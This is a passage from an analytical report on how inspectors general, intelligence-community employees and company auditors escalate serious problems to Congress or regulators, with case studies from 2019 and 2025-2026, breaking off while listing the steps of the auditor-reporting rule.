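Inspectors general told GAO that they send few seven-day letters because they usually settle serious problems informally first, and that the possibility of a letter helps them do it. In the 1998 survey, 32 of the 46 who expressed a view found the procedure useful to a great or very great extent, even though none of them had reported using it since 1990. Three wrote that the threat of a letter gets immediate results. Another had threatened to send one twice, and the agency had complied both times.

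Representative Darrell Issa, a California Republican who chaired the House oversight committee, objected to the same practice in 2012. In a letter to 73 inspectors general on August 3, he complained that they were using the threat of telling Congress as leverage over their agencies. When the threat worked, Congress never learned about the problem. "Inspectors general should proactively provide information directly to members of Congress", he wrote, according to Federal News Network. His main example was the General Services Administration, whose inspector general had uncovered lavish spending on an $800,000 conference in Las Vegas. Congress didn't hear about that investigation until it was almost a year old, at about the same time as the press. Issa asked each office how many seven-day letters it had sent since January 2009, and whether it had found serious wrongdoing that it never reported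 to Congress.

Calvin Scovel, the Transportation Department's inspector general, replied on August 24 that his office had sent no seven-day letters in that period, but that he knew of no serious or flagrant problem at the department that Congress had not heard about (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2012). His office had given testimony or statements for 31 committee hearings since January 2009, or about one every six weeks. It also sent committee staff a monthly summary of its work, briefed them on new issues and spoke to them informally by phone and email.

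Scovel's answer is persuasive for his own office, if his description is accurate. It shows that Congress can be well informed even when an inspector general sends no seven-day letters. It doesn't show that other offices were as open, and the Las Vegas case suggests that at least one was not. Issa's complaint is also hard to test from outside, because when the threat of a letter succeeds, no letter is sent. An office that settles every serious problem with a private warning and an office too timid to send a letter would both report zero letters to GAO.

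The Act's wording supports Issa's view. It requires inspectors general to report "immediately" and "whenever" they become aware of a particularly serious or flagrant problem, which leaves little room for holding a letter back as leverage. According to GAO, a 1988 review by the House Committee on Government Operations found that inspectors general saw the letter as a last resort for forcing an agency to act, but that finding describes their practice ten years after Congress created the procedure, not what the Act requires.

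Sheehan also waited, sending the EPA letter 20 days after Jackson refused the second interview and after warning Wheeler with a draft. I think that delay is defensible, because one employee's refusal arguably becomes flagrant only when his superiors decline to act. The same reasoning would not justify a delay in reporting a large fraud or a danger to the public, which is already serious when the inspector general learns of it.

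### What a rarely used letter can still do

The evidence that threats work is mainly a few anonymous answers to one survey, from officials describing their own effectiveness. Still, threats could plausibly work because agency heads often find it easier to fix a problem than to explain it to several committees within a week, and an inspector general can start that deadline without anyone's permission. A threat can work for years without being carried out, as long as agency heads care what Congress thinks and believe the inspector general would follow through. The EPA case suggests that the threat is unreliable when an agency head has decided to put up with the criticism.

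Even then, the letter forces the agency head either to forward an unwelcome report or to openly break the law. Wheeler forwarded the report, and his written comments and Leopold's opinion committed the agency to a position that Congress and the public could examine, which was more than Sheehan had obtained from several weeks of emails and meetings.

An inspector general who only wants to inform Congress can do so more simply. Public Citizen recounts that when the Education Department withheld documents in 2025, the acting inspector general wrote to House committees directly. The seven-day letter is more useful for getting a prompt answer from the agency head, whose comments are due with it.

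Congress could also attach consequences to the letter. In 1998 the Congressional Research Service listed, without endorsing it, a proposal to let inspectors general halt a specific project after reporting particularly serious or flagrant problems in it. Only one earlier official, the Inspector General for Foreign Assistance, whose office no longer exists, had held a similar power. The proposal would give agency heads a much stronger reason to respond, but it would also bring back some of the conflict of interest that the 1978 Act was meant to remove.

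## Inspectors general who wrote to Congress directly, 2025 and 2026

An inspector general can write to congressional committees directly under the general duty to keep Congress informed. This gives the agency head no advance time with the letter. By contrast, EPA head Andrew Wheeler had the agency's seven-day letter for a week before Congress saw it, and he had seen a draft five days before receiving it. An acting inspector general wrote to Congress directly in 2025, another was reportedly about to, and a Senate-confirmed inspector general did so in 2026. The two acting officials lost their posts and the Senate-confirmed one kept his, but it is hard to show that the letters were the reason for these outcomes.

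### Education: twelve days from letter to notice

On April 2, 2025, the inspector general's office at the Education Department told Congress that it would review the effects of the department's staff cuts and begin publishing results that summer. On May 23 the Department of Education Office of Inspector General (2025) wrote again to say that it would not meet that schedule. René Rocque, the acting inspector general, addressed the letter to leaders of two House committees and of the appropriations subcommittee that funds the department, and copied the secretary. She cited "our dual reporting requirement" as her reason for writing and did not invoke the seven-day procedure.

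Rocque's staff had spent six weeks granting the department extensions and had met its officials as recently as May 22. On May 23, a department lawyer emailed to cancel scheduled interviews and insist that a lawyer attend any new ones. Rocque reported this in the letter she signed that afternoon, long before it appeared in her office's semiannual report.

On June 4 President Trump gave Congress 30 days' notice that he would replace Rocque with Heidi Semann, an investigator from the inspector general's office at the Federal Reserve Board. Semann took over in July and Rocque went back to being deputy, according to Government Executive's *2 independent watchdogs quietly replaced by Trump*.

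Trump had tried to replace Rocque before she wrote the letter, so those twelve days may be less damning than they look. On April 14 he sent Congress a similar notice naming Richard Smith, a senior career official in the department, but there is no sign that Smith ever took over. The president may choose only someone who works in an inspector general's office, which Smith apparently did not, so the June notice may have been a second attempt to carry out the April decision. Also on June 4, Trump gave notice that he would replace the acting inspector general at the Commerce Department, whom senior House members of both parties had wanted out of the job in 2024. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch* treats the replacement of Rocque as part of a campaign against independent oversight.

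The April notice doesn't rule out retaliation, though. It came twelve days after Rocque's office announced its reviews of the staff cuts, so Trump may have objected to the reviews rather than to the letter. Or he may just have wanted his own choice in the post. In both notices he wrote that new leadership would better reflect the "changed priorities" of his administration, which fits any of these explanations.

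The office got only some of what it wanted from the letter. It published its report on the staff cuts about a year later than Rocque had planned, with the dispute over access still unresolved.

### Housing: a letter Allen was preparing

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Joe Allen, chief counsel in its inspector general's office, became acting inspector general in April 2025, according to FHFA-OIG's *Meet the Inspector General*. On Saturday, November 1, a White House personnel official emailed him that his position was terminated, effective immediately, "due to changing priorities". FHFA-OIG (2025) later released the email in response to a Freedom of Information Act request.

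Three people told Reuters that Allen had been preparing a letter to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating with his office. *Trump ousts watchdog of US housing regulator involved in mortgage probes* (Lynch, Prentice and Taylor) does not report what kind of letter it was, and that remains unknown. The sources said the agency's director, Bill Pulte, would typically have been notified of such a letter. That could describe either a seven-day letter, which Allen would have sent to Pulte to forward, or a direct letter copied to Pulte, like Rocque's.

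Reuters could not determine whether Pulte knew about the letter. If nobody outside Allen's office did, it can't have prompted Allen's removal. The sources pointed to another possible cause. Four of them said Allen had tried to give key information to the federal prosecutors pursuing Letitia James, New York's attorney general, for mortgage fraud. Pulte had suggested that case to the Justice Department, and Trump had publicly called for charges. Two sources said the Constitution required Allen to turn the information over, and a third said it might be relevant to discovery, in which prosecutors share evidence with the defense.

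Allen had written to Congress before, in a September 24 letter to Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee. Garcia (2025) cited that letter when he wrote to Pulte about criminal referrals. Allen stayed in office for more than five weeks after writing to Garcia.

Government Executive's *Housing regulator watchdog ousted* reports that Trump had replaced at least five acting inspectors general by early November, and it links only Rocque and Allen to complaints about non-cooperation. With this many replacements, some will happen close to the date of a letter by chance. Two out of five is a large share, but the sample is too small to show a pattern.

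On November 10, Democratic senators Reed (2025) and Elizabeth Warren wrote to Trump that Congress had received no notice or explanation, and asked for an explanation by November 19. The agency's website listed the post as vacant. It is unclear whether Congress received the letter Allen was preparing.

### Thirty days' notice, with reasons

The president can remove an inspector general he appoints without showing misconduct, but he must write to both houses of Congress 30 days beforehand with a "substantive rationale" and disclose any open or completed inquiry into the official. Agency heads must do the same for most of the inspectors general they appoint. The Congressional Research Service counts 63 of the 70 offices under this rule. A few inspectors general have stronger protection. Where a board runs the agency, two thirds of its members must agree to the removal in writing, and the Postal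 Service's inspector general can be removed only for cause.

A president could get around the waiting period by suspending the inspector general during it. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* explains that the law therefore also requires 15 days' notice of a suspension, unless the president determines that the official poses a threat to other employees, government property or legitimate government interests.

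Acting inspectors general come under a separate provision. When one of the large agencies loses its inspector general, the office's "first assistant" takes over automatically. The president may install someone else after giving Congress 30 days' notice, but that person must have worked in an inspector general's office for at least 90 of the 365 days before the vacancy. Reed and Warren applied the ordinary removal rule to Allen, but an acting official's only protection may be the notice before a substitute takes over. In Rocque's case, Trump gave the notice and then replaced her, so complying with the provision only gave Congress a month to object.

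On January 24, 2025, Trump removed 17 inspectors general without giving Congress 30 days' notice. The emails they received, quoted in Garcia (2025), used the same phrase about "changing priorities" that the White House later used with Allen. Eight of the inspectors general sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, they argued that Trump had given Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor a specific reason for each removal.

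The government replied that the law does not make a president wait 30 days, according to Law360's *STORCH et al v. HEGSETH et al* (2025). Eric Soskin, a former Transportation Department inspector general, sided with the president on constitutional grounds. His *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025) argues that the president may remove executive officers at will and that the narrow exceptions do not cover inspectors general. Trump took the same view in his notices about Rocque. He called them a "courtesy" and denied that Congress can limit his power to remove any officer. The argument is serious because inspectors general work in the branch that the president heads. But a duty to give notice and reasons still lets the president decide whom to remove, so it restricts him much less than a ban on removal without cause would.

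On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes concluded that Trump had almost undoubtedly broken the Inspector General Act, but she refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general. She wrote that the missing notice was "a statutory violation, not a structural breach" (quoted in Government Executive, 2025), and that Trump could lawfully remove them again after 30 days. She postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

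The Supreme Court has since held in *Slaughter* that the president must be able to remove his "subordinates". *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) argues that the decision leaves in place an 1886 precedent that allows Congress to restrict the removal of "inferior officers", who work under more senior officials. A federal district judge agreed in a case about an emergency agency's finance chief. The 1886 case concerned an appointment by a department head, so it may give more protection to the 35 inspectors general appointed by agency or entity heads than to the eight who sued, who were all presidential appointees.

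In July 2026 Judge Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, and to schedule a conference for the week of August 24. As of late July, 18 months after the dismissals, the eight had won no remedy.

### Homeland Security: 11 refusals and 73 days

Joseph Cuffari, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, was confirmed by the Senate during Trump's first term and kept his post through the January 2025 dismissals. On December 19, 2025, he asked Secretary Kristi Noem to resolve repeated refusals to give his office access to records. The department's general counsel, James Percival, replied 42 days later, demanding more justification. On March 2, 2026, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2026) wrote to the leaders of three congressional committees that the department had "systematically obstructed" its work.

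Cuffari treated the December letter as a report of unreasonable refusals, which has no seven-day deadline. If he had sent it under the seven-day procedure, Noem would have had to forward it by December 26.

Cuffari gave a weak legal basis for the March letter. He cited a 2025 law and the explanatory statement for the department's 2024 appropriations, but conceded in a footnote that these authorities had technically lapsed. He relied instead on an "inherent obligation" to tell the committees when the department hinders his office. The lapse probably makes little difference, since his dual reporting duty still applied.

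Cuffari attached a list of 11 refusals. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had cut off his staff's access to a database they had used for about ten years. The Transportation Security Administration gave auditors extracts from a passenger-screening system but no direct access, so the auditors could not validate the extracts. The department's intelligence office would not admit his staff to two restricted programs, even though the outside agencies that owned the information had approved. One of those refusals held up a review related to the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump.

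The list has one entry for each refusal rather than each stalled project, and three of the 11 entries concern the same criminal investigation. Cuffari considered that investigation the worst case. The department had offered his office access to a counterintelligence database, but on conditions that would have required it to reveal details of the investigation, possibly to people connected with its subjects.

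Percival thought the requests were too broad. He accused Cuffari's office of wanting "continuous, unlimited, and real time access" to all the department's systems and warned of "fishing expeditions". Cuffari rejected both claims. Percival also complained that Cuffari would not answer "basic questions" about what he wanted, according to The Independent's *DHS watchdog that accused agency of 'obstruction'*. Noem told a House committee on March 4 that Cuffari could see anything if he supplied a "scoping memo" explaining what a review covered. The department added that its classified servers hold other agencies' information, as The Hill reported in *Noem denies blocking investigations, as inspector general says he's been 'systematically obstructed'* (2026), which QOSHE republished.

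The department has a reasonable point about direct access. The Act entitles an inspector general to "all records" and other materials, but that may not include a permanent login. Its point about other agencies' secrets is much weaker for the two programs whose owners had already agreed, and several of the databases concern immigration enforcement. Scoping memos are normal for audits but not for investigations, where they could warn suspects. Mark Greenblatt, a former Interior Department inspector general whom Trump dismissed in January 2025, told The Hill that he had never heard of an inspector general providing one for an investigation.

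### The power to stop a review

Noem had a lawful way to block some of this work. Section 417 of Title 5 lets the Homeland Security secretary deny access to sensitive information or end a review on national security, intelligence and similar matters. The secretary may do so only to protect the information, to preserve national security or, on a very broad third ground, to prevent "significant impairment to the interests of the United States". The secretary must notify the inspector general of the reasons in writing, and the inspector general must then tell Congress whether he agrees. Cuffari wrote that no secretary had ever sent him such a notice.

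In February Duckworth (2026), a Democratic senator from Illinois, complained to Noem that Percival had repeatedly reminded Cuffari's office of this power without being asked. Percival had also demanded a list of every active audit, inspection and criminal investigation. Duckworth called the reminders an implied threat and suspected they were why the office had been slow to investigate a fatal shooting by Border Patrol agents.

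A department spokeswoman answered that Congress had passed the law and could change it, according to Government Executive's *DHS implies it will stop certain oversight investigations, senator alleges* (2026). Percival said that neither he nor Noem had tried to halt an investigation, and that Noem needed the list to judge whether using the power might ever be appropriate.

His explanation is possible, since a secretary can't assess an investigation she has never heard of. But unlike an order under section 417, a reminder requires no written reasons or report to Congress, so it could discourage the office without the same scrutiny. There is some evidence against a general chilling effect. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Inspector General launches investigations into ICE, CBP* (2026) records that Cuffari's office announced eight reviews, most of them about immigration enforcement,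 on the day of Duckworth's letter.

### What followed the Homeland Security letter

The day after Cuffari wrote to Congress, Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, confronted Noem with the letter at a hearing. He said he would use procedure to hold up Senate business until the department answered his questions, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security Department is stonewalling watchdog investigations, GOP senator alleges*. The Senate homeland security committee told Percival it was investigating the allegations.

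Markwayne Mullin replaced Noem later in March. The letter may have contributed to the change, but Noem was also facing criticism over two fatal shootings in Minneapolis and delays in disaster aid. Mullin later said that the inspector general had several active investigations and that nobody had briefed him on the details, the Miami Herald reported.

It is less clear whether Cuffari got his access. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline, which runs to late June, lists no restoration of database access. By April, a funding lapse had forced his office to pause about 85% of its audits and reviews. Cuffari was still in office on July 1, when he opened a review of how the department had reassigned senior staff under Noem, according to Federal News Network's *DHS IG investigating reassignments of senior staff under Noem*.

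Cuffari keeping his job is poor evidence that Senate confirmation protects an inspector general who writes to Congress, because the eight inspectors general who sued over their dismissals had also been confirmed. Trump even had a reason to remove Cuffari. In 2024 a panel of inspectors general and other federal officials found that he had abused his authority and engaged in substantial misconduct, and recommended action "up to and including removal". President Biden did not discipline him.

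### What a direct letter gains and what it can cost

A direct letter lets the inspector general choose when to inform Congress, which committees to write to and what to enclose, but a seven-day letter arrives with any comments the agency head adds. Rocque's letter gave only her own summary of the department's argument. Cuffari enclosed Percival's reply, as Percival's assistant had asked him to do if he went to Congress. The committees could therefore judge Percival's argument and tone themselves. In the reply, Percival had warned that notifying Congress about the access problems would be in "bad faith and bordering on material misrepresentation".

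How soon a direct letter goes out depends on the inspector general. Rocque wrote on the day the department canceled her interviews, while Cuffari waited 31 days after Percival's answer. A direct letter also doesn't set a deadline for the agency to answer.

Writing to Congress also does not make a complaint public, because the recipients decide whether to release it. Cuffari marked his letter for committee use only, and the public can read it because Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate homeland security committee, attached it to a letter of his own.

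The main drawback of writing to Congress directly is that the author risks retaliation. Rocque lost the leadership of her office but remained its deputy, and it was unclear in November whether Allen would return to his old job as chief counsel. The two cases don't prove retaliation, but they could still deter other acting inspectors general from writing. Both officials lost their posts around the time of a letter, and a judge who thought earlier removals unlawful would not reverse them.

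Warning the agency early, as Sheehan did at the EPA by sending Wheeler a draft, is especially risky for an official who is easy to replace, because it gives the administration time to remove them. Rocque's complaint had already reached Congress when Trump announced her replacement, but Allen, if Reuters's sources are right, lost his post before he could send his. An acting inspector general who expects to be dismissed therefore has a good reason to write to Congress before negotiating with the agency.

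## Urgent complaints in the intelligence agencies, 2019 and 2025-2026

Rocque could describe the Education Department's refusals in an ordinary letter to Congress, but an employee of an intelligence agency often can't, because the evidence of wrongdoing may be classified. Congress created a procedure for such employees to take an "urgent concern" to its intelligence committees through an inspector general. It is the closest public model for anyone whose finding is both serious and secret, including AI safety staff whose evidence is a trade secret. Complaints about President Trump in 2019 and the director of national intelligence in 2025 both stalled, at different points in the procedure.

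### The steps in the law

The director of national intelligence coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies, and a separate inspector general examines the programs under the director's authority. Section 3033(k)(5) of Title 50, in the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, lets an agency's employees, people on loan to it and its contractors' employees bring that inspector general an urgent concern that they intend to report to Congress. Former employees qualify if the matter dates from their time in the job. An urgent concern can be:

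- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency relating to the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity, as long as it is a matter of national security and not a policy disagreement;
- a false statement to Congress, or a willful withholding from Congress, on an important fact about an intelligence activity;
- a reprisal, or the threat of one, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern.

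After the employee confirms that they intend to go to Congress, the inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint "appears credible". If it does, the inspector general sends it to the director, who has seven calendar days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees with any comments. This second step resembles the seven-day letter, except that an employee starts the process.

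If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may contact the committees directly. The employee must first send the director, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact Congress, and then get and follow the director's instructions for doing so securely. The law sets no deadline for those instructions. In the meantime, the employee may tell committee members and their staff that a complaint exists and when it was filed, but this permission does not cover its contents.

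The procedure thus gives employees a right to escalate complaints but not to publish them. It restricts who may receive secret information, but the agency cannot keep that information entirely to itself. Since December 2024, the law has treated a disclosure to the inspector general as authorized even if the employee was not cleared to see the information, as long as the employee follows the security rules when making the disclosure. A nondisclosure agreement does not override this.

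The inspector general must generally protect the employee's identity, and the law forbids reprisals. But no court may review what the director or the inspector general does under the procedure, so an employee can't sue to make either of them pass a complaint on.

### The complaint about the Ukraine call

On August 12, 2019, the office of Michael Atkinson, then the inspector general of the intelligence community, received a complaint about a July telephone call between Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The complainant had not heard the call but, based on White House officials' descriptions of it, believed that Trump had pressed Zelensky to take an official action that would help Trump's 2020 campaign. Atkinson noted some signs of political bias in the complainant but found the complaint credible. He sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on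 August 26, fourteen days after his office received it.

Maguire did not forward the complaint. His general counsel asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives authoritative legal advice within the executive branch, whether the law required him to. The office's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that the law did not. The classified version is dated September 3, one day after Maguire's seven-day deadline, and the unclassified version followed on September 24.

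At the time, the first kind of urgent concern had to relate to an intelligence activity "within the responsibility and authority" of the director and involve classified information. The office reasoned that the president is not part of the intelligence community and that the alleged misconduct took place in a diplomatic conversation, not an intelligence operation. It said the inspector general's job was "to watch the watchers", meaning the intelligence agencies, not to investigate the foreign threats those agencies study. It cited its 1989 opinion that an inspector general generally can't do the agency's own job. Since the complaint did not meet the definition, none of the later steps applied, including Maguire's duty to forward it. An alleged crime was a matter for the Justice Department, whose Criminal Division already had the complaint.

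Atkinson thought the director's responsibilities covered the matter. The director oversees the agencies' work against foreign interference in elections, and Trump had ordered the director to assess any such interference after each federal election. Atkinson also observed that a senior official who sought foreign help in an election could face serious counterintelligence risks.

The council of inspectors general sided with him in a letter of October 22. Michael Horowitz, the council's chair and the Justice Department's inspector general, signed it. The council argued that Congress had entrusted the decision about urgency to the inspector general. It also pointed to a second allegation in the complaint, that White House lawyers had put the record of the call on a computer system reserved for highly secret intelligence. The council thought misuse of such a system would fall within the director's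 operations.

The Office of Legal Counsel (2019) replied three days later. It read the law as requiring the inspector general to decide only whether a complaint was credible. In its view, neither he nor the director had the final say on whether a complaint was urgent, so every official in the chain had to check that it met the legal definition. The office also answered that Atkinson had not relied on the allegation about the computer system, and that Maguire had testified it was outside his authority.

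The narrow reading of the definition was defensible, because the words "funding, administration, or operation" would hardly limit it if any subject the agencies study counted as an intelligence activity. The argument that each official must check the definition independently is harder to accept, because it lets the last official in the chain stop a complaint that the inspector general has already approved. In 2019 the last official was a presidential appointee, the complaint was about the president, and the advice came from another part of the president's administration.

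### How the complaint reached Congress anyway

Atkinson could also go to the committees under section 3033(k)(3), which requires the inspector general to notify them immediately of any difference with the director that affects the inspector general's duties and that the two can't resolve. On September 9, four weeks after receiving the complaint, he told the House intelligence committee that it existed.

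According to the Office of Legal Counsel, Maguire supported this notification after consulting the office. The notification began a negotiation with Congress that led Trump to release the complaint, Atkinson's letter and the record of the call. The Justice Department never gave up its legal position, but that position was no longer enough to keep the complaint secret once the committee knew that it existed and that the director was holding it. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

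### The 2026 criticism of Atkinson's inquiry

In April 2026 the director's office published declassified records of Atkinson's inquiry with a press release, ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026). Much of the release is political invective, but it also makes specific criticisms. Atkinson's team interviewed only four people: the complainant, a friend of the complainant who had helped write a 2017 intelligence assessment about Russian election interference, and two character references. None of them had firsthand knowledge of the call. Atkinson knew a transcript existed but never asked for it. When investigators asked who else knew about the disclosure, the complainant did not mention having already spoken to Democratic staff on the House intelligence committee.

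The strongest criticism concerns the transcript. It was the best evidence available, and if the White House had refused to provide it, Atkinson could have reported the refusal to Congress. The complainant's omission also matters, since Atkinson was assessing that person's credibility. The criticism about secondhand evidence is weaker, because the law gave Atkinson 14 days to decide whether a complaint appeared credible and did not require firsthand knowledge. He testified that he had not tried to establish whether all of the alleged actions took place.

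The central allegation also held up fairly well. *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (Klepper, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Trump asking Zelensky for a "favor" during the call, which was to announce an investigation of Democrats including Joe Biden. ODNI points out that the Justice Department later found no campaign finance violation, but that is a legal conclusion, not a finding about what Trump said.

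ODNI accuses Atkinson of having "ignored" both the legal guidance and Maguire when he wrote to the House committee, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote in 2019 that Maguire had supported the notification.

Tulsi Gabbard, the director whose office published this material, had a personal stake in the subject because a complaint about her own conduct had reached congressional leaders ten weeks earlier.

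### The complaint about Gabbard

That complaint was filed in May 2025. The complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, who had also represented the 2019 complainant, would not identify his client, the client's employer or the allegations. On February 2, 2026, he said that Gabbard had kept the complaint from Congress for eight months on the grounds that it needed a legal review, and that the delay was unjustified.

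Gabbard's press secretary, Olivia Coleman, denied any delay but said the amount of classified detail had made the review "substantially more difficult". Gabbard's office also said that the acting inspector general at the time had found the complaint not credible. That official had started work under President Biden, and Coleman stressed that Gabbard had not selected that person. This is a reasonable point in Gabbard's favor, but she is the person accused, and the description of the finding comes from her office. The inspector general's office did not immediately answer questions from the Associated Press, Klepper reported.

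If the complaint was not credible, Gabbard had no duty to forward it within seven days. The complainant then had the right to approach the committees directly, but needed security instructions from Gabbard to do so.

Also on February 2, the inspector general made the complaint available to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both houses and the senior members of both parties on the intelligence committees. Two of the eight, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, wrote to Gabbard on February 24, in a letter released by Warner's office (2026). They wrote that the inspector general had given several reasons for the delay, including Gabbard's statement that her former acting general counsel, Charles Newman, "had never informed" her that she still had to provide security instructions. As they understood it, she had still not provided any.

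Gabbard's explanation is hard to reconcile with Coleman's denial that there was any delay. Her explanation may still be true, since the head of a large organization relies on lawyers to pass on such requests. If so, one lawyer's failure to mention a request blocked the complainant's legal route to Congress for months. The inspector general's office should have noticed, because both the request and the instructions have to pass through it.

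The eight leaders received heavily redacted material. They asked for the intelligence report on which the complaint relied, but Gabbard's office replied that it could not supply an unredacted copy because executive privilege, the president's claim to keep certain communications confidential, had been asserted. Warner and Himes called this unprecedented for such a report and asked whether Trump himself had asserted the privilege. Press reports said the intelligence involved a conversation about Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, which Warner and Himes could not confirm. They argued that if the reports were right, privilege could not apply because Kushner was not a senior administration official.

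The complaint may well have been baseless, as Gabbard's office maintained. But the members of Congress who normally see the most sensitive secrets could read the accusation but not the evidence, so they had no good way to check.

### Who decides what is urgent

Congress responded to the 2019 dispute with two laws in 2022, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. In March it gave the inspector general "sole authority" within the executive branch to determine whether a complaint is an urgent concern. In December it widened the definition of an urgent concern to cover any intelligence activity of the federal government, whether or not the director is responsible for it, and required that the concern involve a matter of national security instead of classified information.

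A director can therefore no longer lawfully do what Maguire did. The Ukraine complaint might still not qualify today, because the definition still requires a link to the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity, and the Office of Legal Counsel relied mainly on that requirement. But Atkinson would now decide whether it qualified. A future administration could also raise a constitutional objection. In a footnote to its 2019 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel mentioned its earlier concerns about laws that require subordinate officials to disclose classified information to Congress, but it did not address the question further.

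The 2022 change also makes a great deal depend on how the inspector general reads the definition. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026), published in May, covers October 2025 through March 2026. In those six months the office received seven urgent-concern complaints and sent none of them to the director or to Congress:

| Outcome | Complaints |
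|---|---|
| Not an urgent concern | 3 |
| Complainant not eligible to use the procedure | 2 |
| Complainant withdrew | 1 |
| Still open | 1 |

Under its flowchart, the office decides whether a complaint meets the definition of an urgent concern before it decides whether the complaint is credible. If the complaint meets the definition but the office does not find it credible, the complainant can still go to the committees under security instructions. If it does not meet the definition, the flowchart marks the process as complete, and the complainant has no direct route to Congress.

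Yet in two of the three rejected complaints, the office's reasons for finding no urgent concern were mostly about the evidence. One complainant alleged that a former employee had told a subordinate to collect intelligence on Americans. The office replied that no collection had occurred, that witnesses contradicted the complainant and that no records supported the claim. The other alleged an abuse of authority, and the office cited speculation, missing corroboration and the complainant's lack of "direct, firsthand knowledge". These are reasons to doubt an allegation. They don't show that it would fall outside the definition if it were true. (The third complaint, about a workplace discrimination case, did fail the definition in the ordinary sense.)

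The office may have been right about all three, and it says it can still examine rejected complaints under its other powers. It may do so in the abuse-of-authority case, where it received new evidence after the 14 days. But Congress kept the direct route open for complaints that an inspector general doesn't believe, and the office seems to be closing that route by treating weak evidence as a failure to meet the definition.

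The report's section on urgent concerns doesn't mention the complaint about Gabbard, which reached congressional leaders during the six months covered. The table counts only new complaints, which probably explains the omission. Someone relying on the public version would still conclude that no urgent concern had reached anyone in Congress in that period.

### When the accused controls the secure channel

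The director has good reason to issue security instructions, because an employee who takes classified papers to the wrong office, or describes them over an ordinary phone line, could do real damage. But the law makes no exception for complaints about the director, so the accused director decides when, and in practice whether, the accuser may speak to Congress.

If the inspector general finds a complaint about the director credible, the director must forward it within seven days. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the director can hold it up indefinitely by not issuing security instructions, because there is no deadline for issuing them. The director can also stop one of the inspector general's investigations to protect vital national security interests, but must then send the committees a statement of reasons within seven days. The director does not have to send a statement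 when failing to issue security instructions.

The inspector general can bypass the director by notifying the committees, as Atkinson did. An unanswered request for instructions could count as an unresolved difference with the director. Section 3033(k)(3) also requires immediate notice to the committees when an investigation or review "focuses on" a presidential appointee in the intelligence community, which includes the director. The law doesn't specify whether the 14-day credibility check is such a review. If it is, the committees should have heard about the Gabbard complaint in the spring of 2025.

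Both kinds of notice depend on an inspector general who is willing to challenge the director and able to get the facts. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community complained in its May report that it has no direct technical access to most records outside the director's office. It often has to request them from units that may be "closely associated with or even led by subjects" of its inquiries, and it expects the resulting delays to affect urgent concerns too.

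Congress last amended the procedure in December 2024, before Gabbard took office. It required complaints to be in writing, with help for employees who need it, and opened the procedure to former employees. It also changed the 14-day period to start at the employee's confirmation. According to the U.S. Code, Congress made amendments to the parallel procedure for other inspectors general who handle intelligence complaints as well. None of the amendments set a deadline for the director's security instructions.

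Under section 306 of S. 4615, the intelligence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 now before the U.S. Congress, an employee would no longer need the director's instructions if the director had not provided them within seven calendar days of the employee's statement. The same would apply at the CIA. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommended passage on August 5. It summarizes section 306 as requiring inspectors general to provide the guidance within seven days, but the bill's wording does not require this of them. The U.S. Code still had the old text on November 11.

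The change would stop a director from blocking a complaint by staying silent, and it would probably have let the Gabbard complainant approach the committees months earlier. It would not help the committees obtain the underlying intelligence. It also sets no procedure for an employee without instructions to deliver classified material safely, so a cautious one might keep waiting for fear of breaking the security rules. Congress could avoid that problem by having someone other than the director, such as the inspector general or the committees' own security staff, give the instructions whenever the complaint is about the director. Gabbard left office in June 2026 (Bolt, 2026, *Tulsi Gabbard Makes a Major Move On Her Last Day As DNI*), but under the current law her successors would have the same control over complaints about themselves.

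## When the auditor of a listed company must go past its board

When an auditor reports serious, uncorrected lawbreaking to the board of a listed company, the company has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. If the auditor has no proof by then that the company has done so, the auditor must tell the SEC. The complainant in the Gabbard case, by contrast, waited months for instructions from the official whom the complaint was about.

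Congress added this rule to the Securities Exchange Act in December 1995, as section 10A(b). Professional standards already required auditors to inform a company's management and board about illegal acts. But the SEC might learn of one only when the auditor left or published a modified audit report. The backers of an earlier version of the bill wanted the SEC to be warned sooner, according to its 1997 release on how it would apply the section.

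### From the auditor to the SEC

The U.S. Code sets out the steps in this order:

1. The auditor comes across information indicating that the company has broken a law, or may have. Any law counts, and the act need not affect the accounts. The auditor decides whether a violation is likely and, if so, what it could do to the accounts, including through fines and damages.
2. As soon as practicable, the auditor informs the appropriate level of management and makes sure that the audit committee knows too, unless the act is "clearly inconsequential". (The audit committee is a group of independent directors who hire and oversee the auditor.)
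3. The auditor must report directly to the full board, again as soon as practicable, if it reaches three conclusions: the act has a material effect on the financial statements, neither senior management nor the board has secured timely and appropriate remedial action, and this failure will probably lead the auditor to resign or to depart from its standard audit report.
4. The company has one business day after the board receives the report to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
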